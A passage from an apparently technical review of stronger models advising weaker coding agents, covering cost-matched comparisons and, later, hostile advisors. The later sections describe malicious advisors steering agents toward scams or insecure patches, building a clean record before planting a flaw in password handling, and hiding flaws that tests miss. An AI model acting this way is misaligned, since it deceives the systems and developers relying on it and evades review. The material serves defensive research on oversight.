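A curve drawn through these points would be misleading because the studies differ in much more than the gap. Gandhi and colleagues gave the weaker model one plan at the start, while Liu's manager could dictate exact changes and then correct the patch. The method alone can make a large difference. With the same two Gemini models on the same 50 SWE-bench tasks, PGR was 0.14 for a plan at the start and 0.83 for advice given up to ten times during the work. Half of the pairs also come from a single company, which may matter because Chong and colleagues found larger gains within a model family.

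The gap between two models can change, and even reverse, depending on the agent software. Thangarajah and colleagues ran the same models in several agent programs on SWE-bench Verified. In mini-SWE-agent, a very simple program that gives the model only a command line, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B resolved 37.6% of the tasks and Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 resolved 15.6%. In OpenCode, a fuller program with a planning stage, SWE-Lego resolved 8.4% and Nex-N1 resolved 26.2%. SWE-Lego did badly there because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of its tool calls.

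The software can also change what kind of hint the executor needs. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Mistral-Medium-3.5's resolve rate fell by 23.2 points when it had no tools except the command line. The share of its failures in which it never found the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. A hint that named the file would probably help it more in this setting than with its usual tools.

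A study of how the gap between the two models affects the gain would need to test many pairs on the same tasks, with the same agent software and advice rules. Gandhi and colleagues come closest, but they tested only six pairs, all in a fixed pipeline where the executor could not run code.

### What the weaker model can gain without hints

A model that fails a task once may succeed on its next attempt. A developer can therefore have a weaker model write several patches and choose the best one. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested this with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from OpenAI, on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano resolved 67.0% of the tasks with one attempt each. The researchers then had it make eight independent attempts at every task and chose among the patches in two steps:

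1. A language model acting as a critic judged each patch separately and could reject it.
2. A language model acting as a comparator looked at the patches in pairs and chose the better one in each pair.

Neither saw the results of the hidden tests. The chosen patches resolved 76.4% of the tasks. At least one of the eight patches was correct on 79.0%, so the method gained 9.4 of the 12.0 points that a perfect choice would have added, or 78%. This share is calculated like PGR, but the ceiling is the best of the weaker model's own patches instead of the stronger model's score.

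#### Producing a correct patch

If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

A model that resolves a task one time in five will produce at least one correct patch in eight attempts about 83% of the time. If its chance of resolving a task is zero, more attempts won't help. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call such tasks blind spots. When they doubled the number of attempts from eight to sixteen, the share of tasks with at least one correct patch rose only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

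The method failed on 118 of the 500 tasks, and on about 105 of these, none of the eight patches was correct. A hint from a stronger model might help on these roughly 105 tasks in a way that more attempts cannot, though faulty tests may make some of them impossible to resolve fairly.

#### Recognizing a correct patch

The comparator does not have to be very accurate if its votes are independent. Suppose it prefers a correct patch to an incorrect one with probability ½ + *σ*. The chance that a majority of *r* votes picks the wrong patch is then at most:

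e^(−2*rσ*²)

In another experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B fixed and let the comparator see the project's code. This raised *σ* from 0.04 to 0.09, which means the comparator's accuracy rose from 54% to 59%. With 301 independent votes, the upper limit on the error would fall from 38% to less than 1%. In practice, the resolve rate improved much less, from 67.0% to 69.6%.

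In the main experiment, increasing the number of votes per pair from one to three raised the resolve rate only from 75.5% to 76.2%, and votes beyond the third added little. This is probably because a model's votes on the same pair are not independent. If it misunderstands the bug, it may choose the wrong patch every time, however many votes it casts. In some other tests, a simple rule chose better than the comparator did, and one comparator was unreliable enough that using it was worse than making no selection at all.

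#### The cost of extra attempts

With three votes per pair, the eight attempts and the selection cost $1.10 per task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite an outside result for Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, which scored 76.4% at $1.05 per task. The settings differed, so the costs are only roughly comparable, but the extra attempts don't appear to have saved money. Without any hints, the extra attempts and selection brought the weaker model up to Opus 4.5's score, which is a PGR of 1. A high PGR in an advised run therefore does not show that the advice caused the gain.

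A model can also use more computation on a single attempt. According to Martin, Fable 5.1 correctly answers about 53% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, at low effort and without tools. At maximum effort it correctly answers about 61%, at more than seven times the cost. The last increase in effort raises the cost by 46% and the score by only about half a point, which is within the noise.

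Another option is to improve the executor's instructions, which requires no advisor during the work. *AdviSD* (2026) tests GEPA, a method that does this automatically. On BFCL, a benchmark for tool use, GEPA raised the average score from 57.8% to 59.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 54.9% to 58.0% for another executor.

### Two models taking turns

Two models of similar strength can also do better together than either does alone. In a blog post, the SWE-bench team describes a version of mini-SWE-agent that picks one of two models at random for each turn. Both models read the full history, so each continues from the other's commands and their results. A version that strictly alternated between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 333 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (66.6%), more than either model alone. Random switching cost about 30 cents per task, roughly midway between the costs of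 the two models.

The team also tried random switching on a sample of 50 tasks:

| Models | First model alone | Second model alone | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 | 32 | 33 | 39 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 32 | 16 | 20 |

The team attributes the first result to GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 being the only two models so closely matched. But GPT-5 mini did as well as GPT-5 on these 50 tasks, and that pair gained nothing. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 come from different companies, so their mistakes may differ more, which would let each correct the other. With only 50 tasks, chance could also explain much of the contrast between the pairs, although the result on all 500 tasks makes it less likely that the advantage of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 was pure luck.

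GPT-5 nano gained little from working with the stronger GPT-5 mini. Mini took about half of the turns, but the pair resolved only four more tasks than nano did alone, a quarter of the gap between the two models. Either model could submit the patch and end the run, so one bad decision by nano could waste mini's work.

Both models run commands and edit code in all of these arrangements, so neither is limited to giving hints. Still, they show that a second model can improve the result without being more capable than the first, so a gain from advice may come partly from having a different model look at the problem.

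### A fair comparison at equal cost

An advised run usually costs more than a solo run by the weaker model, so a higher score may reflect the extra computation. One way to check is to give the weaker model the same budget without an advisor and let it make more attempts or reason for longer. This comparison shows whether the money is better spent on advice or on more work by the weaker model. It doesn't isolate the effect of the advice's content, because a consultation also interrupts the work and may lead to another round of revision.

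To isolate the effect of the advice's content, a copy of the weaker model should write the advice in the control run. The copy would receive the same instructions and record of the work as the stronger model, and would advise at the same moments under the same length limit. Its advice would cost less, so the executor in the control run could spend the difference on more reasoning or another attempt. The two runs would then cost the same, and any remaining advantage of the stronger model's advice would have to come from its content.

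Suppose the weaker model resolves 40% of the tasks alone, 46% in this control run and 55% with the stronger model's advice. In the usual comparison, the advice appears to add 15 percentage points, but the weaker model gains 6 of those in the control run without the stronger model, and the other 9 come from the content of the advice.

Several studies use part of this design. Liu tested GPT-5-mini as its own manager, and one baseline in *AdviSD* uses the executor's own model as the advisor. Thangarajah and colleagues compared an executor with no plan, with its own plan and with a plan from a stronger model, and allowed it up to 100 turns for the repair in each case. They report substantial gains from better plans. But a stronger model's plan costs more to write, and equal limits on turns don't make the total costs equal.

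#### ARIA against a second attempt

A simple calculation can sometimes rule out extra attempts as the explanation for a gain. On SWE-bench, Gemini 3 Flash cost $11.48 alone and $22.09 with advice timed by ARIA, so the same money would have paid for slightly less than two solo attempts per task. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of two succeeds with probability 2*q* − *q*², which is at most 2*q*. Two attempts can therefore at most double the resolve rate, from 18.0% to 36.0%, even if a perfect checker always picks the right patch.

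With ARIA, Flash resolved 48.0% of tasks. Both figures are subject to sampling error, but a real checker would make mistakes and cost money, so extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the gain. Sowietzki and colleagues also tested FrugalGPT, a cascade that hands some tasks to the stronger model. It resolved 31.3% and cost $22.61, slightly more than ARIA.

The same calculation is less favorable to advice when the weaker model already does well. On SWE-bench Pro, a second attempt at every task could in theory raise Sonnet 5's score from 75% to 94%, compared with 84% with Fable 5's advice. This assumes that each attempt has the same 25% chance of failing every task and that a perfect checker chooses between the patches. In practice, Sonnet 5 would fail many of the same tasks again, but a gain of a few points is plausible. Sonnet 5 alone costs 75 cents per task, according to the SuperDataScience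 podcast transcript, so two attempts would cost about $1.50 before any checking.

More reasoning is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gain than more attempts, because it can help a model solve tasks that it would otherwise fail every time. Anthropic reports that Sonnet at medium effort with an Opus advisor performs about as well on coding tasks as Sonnet alone at its default effort, and costs less. The advice therefore replaced some of Sonnet's own reasoning but didn't improve the result. ARIA lacks a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash alone, with its effort raised until 50 tasks cost about $22.

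## When the advice may be wrong or hostile

The most useful hints contain something the weaker model could not have worked out alone, which also makes them the hardest for it to check. For example, a model that couldn't find the cause of a bug may not notice when an advisor names the wrong one. The weaker model gains little if it follows only advice it already agrees with, but if it follows all advice, it depends entirely on the advisor's honesty.

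There is some room between these extremes, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that models able to solve 60% to 74% of a set of coding and logic problems correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the advantage is smaller than it looks. Still, a model that would never have suspected the save routine in the plotting library can test that hint by saving a figure twice and comparing the files.

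Most of the gains in the earlier sections come from experiments that assumed honest advice. *ORACLE-SWE* told the agent to trust its signals fully. Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the executor to give the advice "serious weight", but to adapt if a step fails or a file contradicts a specific claim. It also tells the executor not to treat a pass on its own test as evidence against the advice, because the test may not cover the problem the advice addresses.

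That is sensible with an honest advisor, but if the advisor is hostile, it weakens one of the executor's few reasons to refuse a harmful change to a working patch.

### When following advice pays

Let *q* be the chance that a piece of advice is bad, *G* the rise in the success rate when the advice is good, and *L* the fall when it is bad. The expected change from following the advice is:

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*

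The advice stops paying when *q* reaches *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), the break-even rate.

Studies of honest advisors give values for *G*, but measuring *L* requires an experiment with deliberately bad advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added wrong suggestions to existing benchmarks. For the SWE-bench tasks, a model that had seen the human fix explored the project and wrote a plausible suggestion that pointed to the wrong file, change or cause. The suggestion was worded as an opinion ("I think the issue is in..."), and the agent still had everything it needed to solve the task.

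| Model | Verified, normal | Verified, wrong suggestion | Pro, normal | Pro, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | 53.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% | 57.5% | 48.0% |

The average loss was 11.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.4 on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.8 had the highest normal score on both benchmarks and still lost more than 11 points on each, so being good at the task did not protect it. The suggestions appeared to come from the user, and a model might give less weight to suggestions from another model. On Verified, the suggestions also replaced any the user had originally made, so part of the loss may come from removing a useful one.

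As a rough example, suppose *G* is 9 points, the gain that Sonnet 5 got from Fable 5's advice, and *L* is 10 points. If 5% of the advice is bad, the expected gain is 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 10, or about 8 points. The expected gain falls to zero when about 47% of the advice is bad. The 9 points already include the effect of any honest mistakes by Fable 5, so *q* here covers only deliberately bad advice.

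An occasional hostile hint hardly matters on these assumptions, which treat a failed repair as the worst possible outcome. Suppose instead that a hostile hint leads the executor to add a security hole one time in five, and that each hole does as much harm as 50 repairs do good. The expected loss from a hostile hint is then 10 repairs, while a good hint gains 0.09 of a repair. The break-even rate of hostile hints falls to 0.09 ÷ 10.09, or about 0.9% (one hint in 112).

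A developer would struggle to show that the rate is that low. If bad hints came at random and someone recognized every one, about 335 good hints in a row would be enough for 95% confidence that fewer than 0.9% are bad. But a hostile advisor's bad hints may not be random. It could give excellent advice on hundreds of ordinary bugs, so that its record looked perfect, and save its one bad hint for the code that handles passwords.

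The formula also assumes that the executor follows all the advice. If it follows a share *f* of the good advice and a share *b* of the bad, and gains or loses nothing when it ignores advice, the expected change becomes:

(1 − *q*) × *f* × *G* − *q* × *b* × *L*

If an executor ignores half of all advice, good and bad alike, both terms halve and the break-even rate stays the same. The rate rises only if the executor ignores bad advice more often than good. Training an executor to follow advice more often raises *f*, but it also raises *b* unless the training teaches the executor to tell good advice from bad.

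### Agents with a malicious advisor

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured both sides of this trade-off with the same agents and tasks. They built three environments from real material:

- **Web navigation (4 tasks).** The agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game. Some of the sites carry viruses or scams, and reaching one ends the task in failure.
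- **Online commerce (10 tasks).** The agent chooses the best deal from four listings for the same kind of item, one of which is a scam.
- **Code merging (10 tasks).** The agent chooses which of four pull requests to merge into a project with a security flaw. One fixes the flaw, and the others only appear to fix it or add new flaws. The agent can read the code but not run it.

The researchers tested six models as the agent, always with GPT-5 as the advisor. GPT-5 is older than most of these models, but the researchers gave it the correct answer to every task, so it had information the agent lacked. They told it to give helpful advice in one condition and, in the other, to steer the agent away from the best choice or toward the worst one. They told the agent only that the suggestions came from an external advisor.

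In one code merging task, the correct pull request stops a website from sending users to an outside address after they log in. The helpful advisor recommended it because it rejects any address that names another host. The malicious advisor called the same check "a paper shield" and described unusual ways of writing an address that might get past it. An agent that can't run the code has to decide whether the objection points to a real weakness or is a pretext.

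| Environment | Alone | Helpful advice | Malicious advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 83.3% | 29.2% |
| Online commerce | 67.8% | 91.7% | 21.7% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 98.3% | 40.8% |
| Average | 71.2% | 91.1% | 30.6% |

Malicious advice lowered the agents' scores by about twice as much as helpful advice raised them. In online commerce, agents given malicious advice scored slightly below the 25% expected from picking a listing at random. Code merging was the only environment where helpful advice raised scores more than malicious advice lowered them.

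The next table gives each model's average over the three environments. The break-even rate, calculated from these averages, is the share of malicious advice at which the model would do equally well with or without an advisor.

| Model | Alone | Helpful advice | Malicious advice | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 100% | 46.7% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 100% | 28.3% | 39% |
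| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 100% | 25.0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 83.3% | 30.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 88.3% | 23.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 30.0% | 7% |

Opus 4.8 has a low break-even rate because it gained almost nothing from helpful advice. In code merging alone, it was the hardest model to mislead, with its score falling only from 70% to 60%. Each environment had 10 tasks or fewer, so differences between individual models are weak evidence, but the overall drop under malicious advice is far too large to be chance.

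Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate the recommended action from −1 (it would defeat the purpose of the task) to 1 (it was the best possible move). The average rating was 0.54 for the helpful advisor's recommendations and −0.47 for the malicious one's. In code merging, the averages were 0.92 and −0.32. The researchers conclude that the agents can tell good recommendations from bad ones, but trust the advisor instead of evaluating its advice. If that is right, the solution is to make the agent evaluate the advice before acting on it.

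### Getting the agent to evaluate advice

The simplest remedy was to warn the agent in its instructions that the advice might be helpful or manipulative, and to tell it to follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct. This raised the average success rate under malicious advice from 30.6% to 48.7%, but lowered it under helpful advice from 91.1% to 75.6%. In code merging, the warning made almost no difference under malicious advice. Wu and colleagues also found that a warning only partly protected against wrong suggestions.

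Robinson and colleagues got better protection from a program they call a vigilance harness, which keeps the advisor's arguments away from the decision. It queries the model three times, each time in a separate conversation:

1. One query reads the advice and reports only which action it recommends.
2. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice.
3. A third chooses an action as if there were no advisor.

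The harness keeps a trust score for the advisor, *λ*, and a fixed estimate of how often the model succeeds alone, *τ*. If the advisor's recommended action differs from the model's own choice, the harness takes the recommended one only when *λ* is greater than *τ*.

The trust score starts at 0.5 and moves after each rating. If *v* is the first rating, the researchers' update rule simplifies to:

*λ* = 0.5 + 0.25 × *v* × |*v*|

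A rating of 0.92 raises *λ* to 0.71, and a rating of −0.32 lowers it to 0.47. If *τ* is 0.67, roughly the agents' solo success rate in code merging, the harness follows the first recommendation and ignores the second. Code merging involves only one decision, so *λ* must end up between 0.25 and 0.75. A *τ* of 0.2 therefore means the harness always follows the advice, and a *τ* of 0.8 means it never does. The published results for code merging fit this:

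| *τ* | Helpful advice | Malicious advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 55.0% |
| Each model's estimated solo rate | 83.3% | 63.3% |
| 0.8 | 68.3% | 66.7% |

With *τ* at 0.5, the harness follows the advice whenever the rating is positive. The agents still scored lower under malicious advice than the 66.7% they scored alone, so they must have rated some of the harmful pull requests positively, which means trust is not the only problem. Even so, 0.5 was the better setting in code merging unless more than two thirds of the advice was malicious, assuming every failure counts equally.

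In the main comparison, *τ* was each model's estimated solo success rate. The harness reduced the harm from malicious advice mostly by reducing the effect of all advice, including helpful advice. Averaged over the three environments, it raised success under malicious advice from 30.6% to 66.9%, close to the agents' solo score of 71.2%. But it also lowered success under helpful advice from 91.1% to 73.9%, less than 3 points above the solo score.

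The harness also depends on accurate ratings. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models were worse at recognizing bad moves, and the simple warning worked better than the harness.

### Misleading teachers and persuasive advisors

The idea that a stronger model could mislead a weaker one predates advisor tools. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a larger model, Flan-T5-XL, explain questions to a smaller one, Flan-T5-Large. The smaller model answered 58% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with its own explanations and 63% with the larger model's.

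For each question, the teacher also predicted how much its explanation would raise the student's confidence in the correct answer. When the teacher explained only the 40% of questions with the largest predicted gains, the student scored 71%. Explaining more questions than that lowered the score because some of the explanations were wrong.

The researchers then reversed the order and had the teacher begin with the questions where it expected to help least or do the most harm. By the time it had explained 60% of them, the student was doing no better than chance. In a separate test, they prompted the teacher with false explanations, which lowered the student's accuracy by only 2 points compared with honest teaching. These were small models and the student couldn't look anything up, but the contrast suggests that a hostile advisor can do a lot of damage just by choosing which questions to advise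 on.

Two studies from 2024 looked at whether a weaker model can tell when a stronger one is wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave a judge a question and two possible answers about a short story the judge could not read. In one condition, a single advisor who had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In another, two advisors argued for opposite answers. The advisors could quote the story, and a tool checked whether each quote was genuine.

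| Judge | No advisor | One advisor | Two opposed advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A judge that always believed the single advisor would score 50%, so the model judges, at 54%, could barely tell right advice from wrong. Their accuracy fell when the single advisor became more persuasive, but rose when two opposed advisors both did, because the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew.

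People who judged a single advisor most often went wrong by failing to get it to reveal the important quotes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar finding from an earlier experiment, in which advisors caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

The judges in that experiment could not see the text, but they were not necessarily less skilled than the advisors. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, coding and logic where the judge saw everything the advisor saw. It also covered cases where the single advisor argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how an honest advisor behaves. On the text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was correct 84% of the time.

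The judges found the advisor equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Such a judge can still score well, but only because its advisor is usually right. Adding an opposing advisor helped judges notice wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones. When nothing was hidden from the judges, two opposing advisors helped them little or not at all compared with answering alone, and the weakest judge did better without them.

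#### What later work adds

Elasky and colleagues help explain why the results vary. They had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct, with or without comments from a critic that was free to agree or disagree with the solution. The comments improved the judgments in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. A single comment provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

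In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge did less of its own checking. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time with input from only the solution's author, but 31% of the time when a critic also commented. It tended to summarize the critic's comments instead of testing them, so a second opinion can make a weak executor less careful.

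*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models as judges. The judges answered questions on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read two opposed advisors, but a single advisor made no significant difference. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.

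Larger panels of model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either. When all the judges on a panel were alike, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. If several copies of the executor discuss a hint, those that correctly object to it could therefore drop their objection.

In all of these experiments, the judge could rely only on arguments. An executor repairing software can also open files and run code, so how well it can guard against a bad hint depends on what the hint contains.

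### Which hints can be checked

| Hint | How the weaker model can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit location | Open the file and see whether changing the code affects the bug | Other places that also need a change |
| Chain of calls leading to the fault | Rerun the example from the issue and record the calls | Which of the calls is at fault |
| Function to use | Read its definition and try it | Unwanted side effects |
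| Failing test | Run it before and after the repair | Whether it demands the behavior that the issue asks for |
| Tests that must keep passing | Run them on the unrepaired code | Relevant tests left off the list |
| Complete patch | Read it and run the tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Design judgment | Compare the arguments for and against | Most of the consequences, which may take months to appear |

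A wrong location usually only delays the executor, provided it looks at the code before editing. A failing test is nearly as easy to check, and it was the most useful signal in *ORACLE-SWE*, so the advice that helps most is not always the hardest to verify. But running a test can't show that it tests the right thing. If a hostile advisor writes a test that requires the wrong behavior, an executor that makes the test pass introduces a bug. The executor has to compare the test with the issue, which again takes judgment.

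Advice such as "keep this cache in the session object, because a global one will cause trouble later" is even harder to check, because no quick experiment will show whether it is right. The executor is then in much the same position as the judges who heard a single advisor.

All of these checks can miss an omission. If an advisor names only two of the three places to edit, nothing it said is false, and both places will look right when the executor opens them. The omission might also be an honest mistake.

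Even an imperfect check can greatly raise the break-even rate. In the earlier example, with a gain of 9 points and a loss of 10, the rate was 47%. If a check catches 80% of bad hints and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, *f* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, and the break-even rate rises to 8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 2.0), or 80%. The check helps only if it can detect the kind of harm the advisor intends. For example, a test of whether the text still grows in a saved figure cannot catch a security hole.

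A check on the advice must also come from somewhere other than the advisor. If the advisor supplies both the plan and its test, a passing test shows only that the two agree. The executor can write its own test from the issue before reading any advice. The harness similarly has the model choose its own action without seeing the advice.

Restricting the advisor to a short list of prewritten messages also limits how much harm it can do, because the guessing bound described earlier applies, but the same bound limits how much it can help.

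### What passing tests leave unchecked

Tests are the executor's best defense against bad advice, but they cover only the behavior that someone thought to test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The task is to add a cache, which stores results so that the program can reuse them. The tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a patch passes even if its cache never stores or finds anything.

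The researchers reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of them. In 34 of these, about 5% of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests missed part of the required change or checked incidental details. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted each task under only one fault. They removed 33 of the tasks, since their engineers did not write new tests, and repaired the other by adding one check.

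These tests failed to confirm the behavior the task asked for, and tests are even less likely to rule out behavior that nobody asked for. A patch can fix the reported bug and also accept passwords it should reject, write private data to a log or slow down when many people use the program. If no test covers that behavior, the patch and the advice behind it both count as full successes. Tests often miss problems in patches written in good faith, too. The maintainers in METR's study would have refused about half of the patches that passed.

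A benchmark that measures advice by resolve rate can't show whether an advisor is safe, because an advisor that planted a hidden flaw in every tenth repair could have the same PGR as an honest one. Someone has to read the patch as well as run the tests. That reader has to notice code that the repair doesn't need, but doesn't have to understand how the advisor found the repair. Unneeded code is much easier to notice in a patch of the typical 15 lines than in one that spans several files.

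### Advice that the developer cannot read

A person or a trusted program can also inspect the advice before the executor acts on it, unless the advice is encrypted. Anthropic's advisor model Opus 4.8 returns plain text, but Opus 5.5 returns an encrypted block. The developer's software has to send this block back unchanged with the next request so that Anthropic's server can decrypt it for the executor.

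A developer who uses an encrypted advisor can't screen the advice for suspicious instructions or have another model judge it. If a flaw turns up later, the developer's records contain the executor's actions and the encrypted block, but not the text of the advice. The developer could ask the executor to restate the advice before acting on it, but the record will be misleading if the executor misunderstands the advice or leaves out a detail.

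A developer can avoid this problem by choosing an advisor that returns plain text, though it may be an older and less capable model. The developer could also call the stronger model directly and inspect its reply before passing it to the executor, but would lose the convenience of the built-in tool.
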